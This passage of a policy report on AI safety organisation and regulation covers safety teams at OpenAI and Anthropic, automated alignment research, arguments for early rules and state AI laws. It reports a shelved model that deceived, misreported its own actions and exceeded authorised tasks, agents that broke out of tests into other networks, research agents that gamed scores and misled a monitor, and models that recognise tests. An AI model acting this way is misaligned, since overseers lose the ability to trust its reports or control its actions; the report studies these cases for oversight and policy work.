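No arrangement is best on all four points, but a company can combine arrangements. It could place specialists in product teams but have them report to a separate head of safety, who would decide their pay and could veto a release. This would keep most of the knowledge and speed without letting the product's manager control a specialist's career, but it would need more specialists than one central team would, and experienced ones are scarce.

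A company could give a safety specialist inside a product team a veto by requiring their signature, and it could give a large central team no power at all. The specialist inside a product team is harder to keep independent, because colleagues who have worked towards a launch for months will put pressure on the person holding it up, regardless of the written rules.

Critics argue that separate safety teams let everyone else stop caring about safety. An engineer who expects a safety team to check the coding agent may check it less carefully herself. The safety team may assume she has already checked it, because she knows the code best. Schuett quotes a similar complaint about three lines of defence, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

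Defenders of separate safety teams reply that checking someone's work need not mean taking over responsibility for it. Under the three lines of defence model, the research lead still answers for the agent after the risk function has reviewed it. A company can reinforce this by having the safety team send a faulty model back to its builders instead of quietly fixing it, so that careless builders lose time. Defenders also argue that closing the safety team would not make engineers more careful, since their deadlines would stay the same and nobody would be checking. The reply is persuasive if managers do hold builders responsible, but the critics would be right about a company that praises its safety team and rewards its engineers only for launches. There are no good studies of this design, so neither side can show how often that happens.

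### OpenAI's dissolved teams

OpenAI has repeatedly closed separate teams and moved their work or staff to other parts of the company. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems much more capable than people, and other research units took over its work. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to new products. In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had closed this team too, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments.

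In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff, which WIRED obtained. He said that demands on safety were growing because the company was training models much more often and releasing them sooner. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement.

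Chen's explanation is reasonable as far as speed goes. A separate team that needs six weeks to review a model is little use to a company that releases one every month, whereas specialists who work alongside the researchers can start their review during training. But faster releases put more pressure on anyone who wants to delay one. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (2026) points out that the safety teams now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. The executive in charge of producing new models therefore also manages the people who judge whether those models are safe. The three lines of defence model would give those people more independence from the builders.

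The closures are weaker evidence about how much safety work OpenAI does. The mission alignment team had only seven members, and Platformer described its purpose as promoting the company's mission, which is different from testing models. Staff who change teams may also continue the same research. The loss of continuity is more certain, because each reorganisation breaks up working relationships and removes a leader whose main job was to argue for safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics and a former leader of safety teams among those who left in the summer of 2026. One of its sources described the wider executive departures as an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Even if that is right, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a manager was removed for performing poorly or for being inconvenient.

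Specialists face pressure at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, said its safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). At both companies, the managers who set up a safety team can also shrink it, move it or ignore it, and specialists have few ways to resist other than resigning.

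### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months after the merger, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of what specialists had found in internal tests. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 to handle complex tasks with less human help. Researchers found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

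The new version was better in some respects, and a company that tested only for ability would have seen mainly an improvement. Jain said it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a hard task (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). The two changes may be related, since training that rewards a model for persisting may also teach it to carry on past a limit, though OpenAI has not established that this happened here. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

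OpenAI made the decision itself, and no outside body had to agree. Jain explained it in public, but the press accounts do not name the executive who approved it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private business should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, all OpenAI employees. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to veto is not limited to one level of management.

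The case shows that specialists who report to a research executive can still affect a launch, but it was a fairly easy test of their influence. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and hoped to train further on the same base model, so it kept most of its investment when it gave up one version. A harder test would be a model that customers loved, that rivals were about to match, and that only the safety team considered seriously dangerous.

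The decision also came at public release, where Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar. To prevent break-ins like the summer's, specialists would need similar influence over internal testing.

### Staff transfers at Anthropic

Anthropic has added people to safety work by moving them from other jobs. By November 2026 it had transferred dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was then moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders, while it delayed its next training run. The projects include highly restricted computing clusters that would make a model's weights harder to steal.

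These numbers are large compared with the 40 technical safety staff listed at Anthropic in the 2025 estimate, although security engineers may make up much of the new group. The transfers suggest that a developer can increase its safety staff much faster than fellowships and universities can train newcomers. Engineers who have built a reinforcement learning system know where a model could exploit it, but they don't necessarily know how to test a model for deception, so experienced specialists will have to spend some time teaching them.

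Outsiders cannot yet judge how much the transfers changed. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the delay might just be part of the company's natural cycle, in which staff and chips move to later stages of training once an earlier stage finishes. Another replied that Anthropic was giving up a lot by moving many researchers away from capability work. How much it gives up will depend on how long they stay away. Managers can send them back if the next model falls behind schedule, so a count of safety staff a year later would be better evidence than the number transferred.

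### Automated alignment researchers

A developer may eventually get more research done by using software than it could by transferring staff. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could correct misbehaviour in other models. The researchers first published the study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then narrowed the claim in the title. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

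The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, reward hacking, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score before trying again. The agents could see one another's results, but they could not see the test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

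The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model from 60% to 90% on a safety benchmark would close three-quarters of the gap to 100%. For each failure, the researchers combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any of them fails to improve, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one. Across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

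For comparison, the researchers recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents received a score after every attempt, while the people submitted each idea once and could not improve it after seeing a result.

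The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates their advantage. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the top score would still be about eight points above the true value. The choice of human figure matters too. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and that people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

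Still, a specialist whose main contribution is to suggest another training method for a familiar, measurable fault may soon have little to add. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. The agents also did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that began with a human idea.

But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They used a version of one published technique in 98% of their attempts on sycophancy. When the researchers removed the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, although the researchers tried this only once. People had also built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues propose that people decide what to measure, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

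People would also have to check for cheating. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. No flagged attempt became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated what they were doing, and Anthropic accepts that future models might not be so open. GPT-6.1 Astra would have made a poor research assistant because it misreported its own actions.

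In a more ambitious experiment, closer to a developer's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agent had been working to improve its results on the same Petri audit that produced the final figure. Anthropic's staff had a wider task, so the small difference does not mean the agent could replace them.

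Much of specialists' work has no benchmark. Nobody can automatically score a list of threats for completeness, or a judgement that an odd event in a log is the start of something serious. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automation is most dangerous for tasks like these. Even agents that are not trying to sabotage the research could produce convincing work with an error that neither they nor the people checking it notice, and a developer would then release an unsafe model believing it was safe. The paper's argument supports keeping human specialists on tasks that are hard to score, but it also means that human approval is not enough. A developer would need people with the time and skill to repeat an agent's work independently, at least for the results on which a release depends.

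## Why act before the danger is visible?

Safety specialists spend much of their time preparing for failures that have not happened yet. A company can simply decide to pay for this. A government finds it harder to justify, because a law restricts people who may never have harmed anyone. The argument for legislating early anyway has four premises:

1. The institutions that manage a dangerous technology take years to build.
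2. AI capabilities grow faster than those institutions do.
3. Some of the harms that AI might cause cannot be undone.
4. The first clear sign of such a harm may be the harm itself.

If all four are true, a government that waits for a clear sign will sometimes respond too late to something it cannot reverse, so it should start preparing earlier. People who accept this conclusion could still disagree about how to prepare. One might want only a bigger testing agency, while another might want a pause.

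In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) defend the premise about institutions. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and draft powers that are lawful and flexible. The premise about irreversible harm is plainly true in some cases, since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. It does not apply to much of the harm AI does now, such as fraud, which courts and insurers can often deal with afterwards.

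The premise about the first clear sign is easier to dispute, though it does have precedents. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious levels of radiation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. But many technologies fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, and engineers learn from the small failures. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on whether AI will also fail in small ways first.

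### Three accounts of the timing problem

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that people can control a technology most easily when they know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, they have built their work around the technology and changing it is expensive. For example, a regulator could easily set conditions on a medical chatbot before any hospital had bought it, but would not know which conditions mattered. Ten years later the regulator would know, but by then thousands of clinics would depend on the product. Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

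The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding under this kind of ignorance, and it has several versions. Winter and Bullock describe a strict one that prohibits any potentially dangerous activity until the people who want to do it prove it is safe. They reject it because it ignores the harm a prohibition can do and would have stopped every revolutionary technology. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate, which comes close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

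Another version applies only to catastrophes. If human extinction is infinitely bad, then even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, so there may be infinite values on both sides. This defeats the argument from infinite values, because the size of each probability then makes no difference and the comparison gives no guidance. But someone who treats extinction as a very large finite loss can still favor caution if they think AI is more likely to cause it than to prevent it.

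Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" with AI. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning from an earlier edition of their report that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities leapt suddenly. The evidence is also getting harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

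### The 34 months to SB 53

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. California's legislature passed SB 53, a fairly light law that makes frontier developers disclose safety information, in September 2025, as Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out. That is a gap of 34 months. If something doubles at a steady rate, its growth over that time is

growth = 2^(34 ÷ doubling time in months)

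One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Estimates of how quickly this length doubles range from roughly every four months to every seven. Over 34 months, it would grow about 29-fold at the slower rate and about 360-fold at the faster one.

The calculation shows how far a technology can advance while legislators are writing a law about it, although the doubling may slow down. But task length is not a measure of danger. A model that can finish a 30-hour accounting job is not 30 times as dangerous as one that can finish a one-hour job, and a short answer that supplies a missing step in making a toxin could do more harm than either job.

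Part of the 34-month delay was a choice about how much evidence to require. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in the summer of 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

Frightened governments can issue orders within weeks, but they cannot acquire the knowledge to write good ones that quickly. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, describes how the Trump administration restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 over security fears. The author thinks the fears were legitimate but says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. The government's testing centre had few people who could have advised the administration. Its new head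 had lost the job within days, and much of its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work.

### When early rules are worth their cost

The test of proportionality, which compares a measure's expected benefit with its cost, can be adapted to a choice between acting now and acting later. Early rules are worth having if

p × r × H > c

Here p is the chance the harm happens before later rules would be in place, r is the share of that harm early rules would prevent, H is the size of the harm, and c is the loss the early rules cause, including useful work they delay or prevent.

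Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harm would cost $500 billion and has a 2% chance of happening before later rules take effect. Early rules would cost $1 billion and prevent a quarter of the harm. Their expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.25 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, which is more than they cost. A sceptic who put the chance at 0.2% would expect a benefit of $250 million and reject them.

People can use the rule without knowing the precise value of p. They only need to judge whether p is above or below the break-even probability, c ÷ (r × H), which is 0.8% in this example. The break-even probability also depends on the cost. A register of large models might prevent just 1% of the harm but cost only $5 million, which would give it a break-even probability of 0.1%, so even the sceptic should support it.

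A rule can also make things worse. If it does, r is negative and no value of p justifies the rule. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. The company still rules out waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It works on some risks now and defers others until more is known about the relevant capabilities, because it expects its safety researchers to spot them in time.

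The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government could also spend a year on research and then decide. Suppose the 2% chance of harm combines a 10% chance that the danger is real with a 20% chance that, if real, it strikes before later rules arrive. Suppose also that a year of research would settle whether it is real. Waiting would then have a 90% chance of saving the $1 billion, an average saving of $900 million, but some of the $2.5 billion benefit would be lost during the year. Waiting is better only if that loss is less than 36% of the benefit.

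The value of waiting depends on whether research would settle the question, how much protection would be lost in a year's delay, and whether a government can repeal a bad rule. If repeal is easy, a bad early rule wastes at most a year or two of costs, so there is less reason to wait. But Winter and Bullock think regulation is hard to change once it exists. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, wants legislators to include a sunset clause, which sets an expiry date, and to collect data on whether the law works.

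### Drug laws, gene splicing and the ozone layer

American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it. The following year Congress, where a reform bill had been stuck since 1933, passed a law requiring drug makers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The law came too late for the people who died in 1937, but from 1960 Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, used it to hold back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Learning from disaster worked here because the country could survive the disaster and the reform was already drafted.

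Biologists acted earlier over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to stop certain experiments, fearing that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with containment matched to the estimated risk. The US government issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared hazards failed to appear. The record doesn't show whether the precautions prevented an accident or there was little to prevent. Either way, they delayed research fairly little, because the stop was short and the rules loosened as people learned more. But the scientists had less at stake commercially than frontier AI developers do.

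In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They acted before most of the skin cancers that a thinner ozone layer would have caused, but after instruments had detected the damage. Chemists had predicted the damage in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, though researchers had not yet settled what caused the hole when governments signed the treaty. Casper and colleagues quote historians who stress that people looked for the damage only because chemists had predicted it.

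These cases suggest that early rules work best when governments can adjust them. American officials loosened the rules on recombinant DNA, and countries later tightened the Montreal Protocol several times. The cases cannot show how often early rules succeed, because people remember successes and disasters more easily than rules that turned out to be pointless.

### The case for waiting

Legislators who write rules for a technology they do not yet understand tend to regulate the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Frazier objects to bills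 in Utah and Washington that would make AI companions remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to software. There is little evidence that these reminders help, and people may learn to ignore them.

Anthropic had the same trouble with its own rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that when the company wrote a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, minor items could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes can be harder to correct in a law, which a legislature may need years to amend, than in a company's own policy.

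Another objection is that nobody knows how likely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do in part when they estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more.

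A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that they round anything below 1% up to 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a lifetime without anyone being able to prove it.

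They conclude that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that officials who impose a burdensome rule must therefore be able to explain the estimate behind it. Their example is restrictions on open-weight models, which would burden the people who benefit from those models in order to prevent a speculative harm.

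Their criticism of the numbers is convincing, but it doesn't show that waiting is safer. Aryeh Englander, replying to their essay on AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also claimed, that they would increase it. Their criticism also applies much more to extinction than to lesser harms. Companies and police have plenty of data on break-ins to computer networks, so an official who wants to regulate hacking by AI agents doesn't need a theory of superintelligence.

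In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests replacing the single probability with a statement of how much evidence there is on each side. If you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one face in six has a star. Up to four in six could have one, because the three unseen faces might all have stars. A guess based on the visible faces would be one in three. Lohn calls the one-in-six figure belief and the four-in-six figure plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

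By the same method, a 25% chance of catastrophe could mean strong evidence or almost none, split one to three in either case. A government might reasonably buy protection if the evidence is strong, but should pay for research first if there is almost none. This helps meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation, because an official can tell the public that the evidence is thin and that the measure is meant to improve it. That explanation would not justify an expensive restriction.

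Early rules also burden useful work. The Hyperdimensional essay argues that a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Delay may also reduce safety, because developers learn from large-scale use which safeguards are too weak and which block legitimate requests. Limiting the best models to a few approved organisations would give more power to groups that already have a lot of it. Frazier worries more about small companies, some of which say they face compliance costs even under laws meant to exempt them. He would limit intervention to proven risks at the frontier and leave ordinary AI products alone. This works for harms that can be proved before they do too much damage, but it gives no protection from a danger that can't be proved until it causes a catastrophe.

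### Who has to produce the evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors called for science-based AI policy, and said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues object that such a standard favours whoever controls the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but published no report that others could learn from. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because a court might later read the document. Unless the law requires companies to record risks, they have good reason not to create the evidence that a regulator may be waiting for.

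Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. The comparison shows that a demand for proof can be insincere, but not that the proof exists in this case. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is indirect and experts disagree about it. The comparison fits better where harm is already documented, as with AI-assisted fraud. Casper and colleagues also criticise five of the seventeen authors for not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer the seventeen authors' argument.

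Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the evidence. They list 15 such process measures and judged in February 2025 that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

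The two camps agree more than their argument suggests. By 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of colleagues were also warning that industries had used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. They wanted governments to require more public disclosure from major developers, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. The new version of their paper also listed several authors' ties to companies. The two camps still disagree, in part, about how much governments should compel developers to do. Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require an independent risk assessment, while Bommasani's group asked them to encourage testing before release. The group also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

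Casper and colleagues underestimate the burden of some requirements. Registering a model means filling in a form, but a serious outside assessment requires skilled people, secure access and time. They answer that leading developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That is a good reply for large companies, but a weaker one for a small developer that falls under the law because of a badly drawn threshold.

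### If-then commitments and radical optionality

An if-then commitment is a promise to have a stated safeguard in place if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a developer might promise that if its model can break into a well-defended company network unaided, the developer will protect the model's weights against theft by a foreign intelligence service before using the model any further. A government can write the same kind of rule into law. People who doubt the capability will ever arrive can agree to the rule along with those who expect it next year, since the doubters would have to do little because of it if they are right. Governments already use such triggers in disaster and fiscal policy.

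The difficulty with this method is setting the trigger. Someone has to choose a test that detects the capability, and SB 1047's cost threshold shows how quickly a proxy for danger can go out of date. A model that has the capability may still score below the trigger if it recognises the test. The trigger also has to be set well below the point of danger, because the model may otherwise become dangerous before the safeguard is built.

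Under Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality", governments would avoid restrictive rules for now but prepare to regulate well if they must. They would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for testing, and let agencies update technical definitions without a new law. The burden on companies could be slight. A reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The proposal is radical in how much public spending it would allow. Winter and Bullock think almost any amount is justified, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because the stakes are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution.

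That reasoning resembles the catastrophic version of the precautionary principle, which Winter and Bullock criticise for having no obvious implications. In both cases an enormous stake makes up for a small probability. But Winter and Bullock would spend taxpayers' money and leave developers free, so a mistake would do less harm and be easier to reverse. Money alone is not enough, however. The United States had a testing centre when the alarm came in June 2026, but according to Hyperdimensional, much of its staff was not allowed to communicate with other agencies. Officials who can see a danger also need the power to act on it. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation is no longer enough if severe risks are appearing.

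### Amodei's change of position

Amodei followed a version of this strategy and later went further. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. It decided to support transparency first and use what that revealed to design precise rules later. The company backed SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In January 2026, Amodei still recommended starting with transparency laws to address loss of control.

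Shakeel Hashim criticized the sequence that same week in Transformer. Amodei himself estimated that extremely powerful AI was one or two years away, and Hashim asked why binding rules would take less than a year when a light disclosure law had taken nearly three. He called the approach a gamble that Congress would suddenly become effective once it had more evidence, and said that a company with Anthropic's beliefs should already be building support for stronger laws.

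By June Amodei was calling for binding regulation modelled on the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for dangers from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. He said the risks were now clearly here, and cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is strikingly good at finding unknown weaknesses in software.

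Waiting had a benefit, because in 2024 Amodei could not have named those four tests with the same confidence, and a law written then might have required the wrong ones. But the sequence was supposed to work through disclosure, and his essay gives little sign that it did. His main example of what changed was a model his own company had built, not something a transparency law had uncovered. He also worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, so he largely concedes Hashim's point about speed. An if-then law passed in 2024 or 2025 could have left the test details to an agency and taken effect when a model like Mythos appeared, without a second campaign to persuade legislators.

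Amodei still applies his old reasoning to the next stage. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon need stricter controls, like those on nuclear materials, but he does not want to write them yet. Hashim's question about lead time applies to those controls too.

### Did the warnings of 2026 come in time?

The agent break-ins of 2026 give some support to people who would rather wait, because the known damage was modest and companies tightened their safeguards afterwards. If AI generally fails like this, society can learn from small accidents, as it did with aircraft, and it is wrong to assume that the first sign of this kind of harm may be the catastrophe itself.

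One of OpenAI's teams saw a warning sign about six weeks before the July break-in, but the company failed to act on it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered other intrusions only weeks or months after they happened. Early requirements to monitor tests and report incidents would have addressed these failures directly. The delays are weaker evidence for early limits on training, because better use of existing information might have been enough.

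A warning is useful only if people can respond before the danger grows too large to contain, and whether they can will differ from one risk to another. Agents that break into networks leave records, and these agents made little effort to hide. A group making a biological weapon would try to leave no trace, and its first successful attack could cause an epidemic. The *International AI Safety Report* raises a similar concern about loss of control. If progress is very fast and models commonly conceal their aims, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for the technical work needed to contain it. The report adds that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialise.

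## Rules that bind developers while work continues

A government that decides to act early must still choose how much to demand of developers. It has seven main legal instruments. They are listed here from lightest to strictest, except for liability, which comes last because it usually applies after something has gone wrong. All seven let companies keep building stronger models as long as they meet the conditions.

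| Instrument | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer's size or a new model | Publish its safety policy and test results | The public and a state's lawyers | A fine |
| Incident reporting | A serious failure | Tell an agency by a deadline | The agency | A fine |
| Mandatory risk assessment | A model's size or abilities | Study the dangers and reduce them | An agency that can demand the evidence | A fine, sometimes a share of revenue |
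| Required audit | A fixed date or a new model | Let outsiders check its claims | Approved auditors | A fine or a bad public report |
| Testing with power to block | A model close to use or release | Hand the model over for tests | An agency or approved testers | An order to hold the model back |
| Licensing | A plan to train, sell or export a model | Wait for permission | A licensing agency | Punishment for acting without a licence |
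| Liability | Harm, or conduct that threatens it | Defend its conduct in court | A judge or jury | Damages, penalties and court orders |

The laws in place in December 2026 mostly use the lighter instruments. Suppose Larkspur, an invented company in San Francisco, earns $2 billion a year, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 computing operations, and wants to sell it in California, New York, Illinois and Europe.

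### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Larkspur is above both thresholds. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and it may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

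New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on Larkspur and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on transparency, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

These laws differ more on incident reporting. California gives Larkspur 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will give it 72 hours. But Larkspur first has to decide whether an event counts. Suppose one of its agents escapes a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and reads another company's files without injuring anyone. Under SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to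 get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer was not testing for such deception. Larkspur could argue that neither clause applies and report nothing.

Democratic committee leaders in the House of Representatives have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). That deadline is shorter than either state's usual one, but companies can ignore the request without being fined.

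Larkspur could also weaken the disclosure rules by writing a framework so vague that the company could hardly violate it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that Anthropic wrote its SB 53 compliance framework separately from its main safety policy, which he takes as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". Having two documents does not prove bad faith, because a company may sensibly not want every internal goal to become a legal duty. But if a law punishes developers for breaking their commitments without requiring those commitments to be strong, every developer has a reason to promise less.

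SB 53's revenue limit spares small firms most of the work of complying. A regulatory framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would spare them too. According to The Decoder, it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The common objection that regulation hurts small firms is stronger against laws that cover every business that uses AI, since a small clinic cannot spread the cost of a lawyer over millions of customers.

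Investors also kept putting money into California after SB 53 took effect. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all US venture capital, according to an August estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the figure is weak evidence of how small firms fared, and nobody knows how much the state would have attracted without the law.

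### Risk assessments that go out of date

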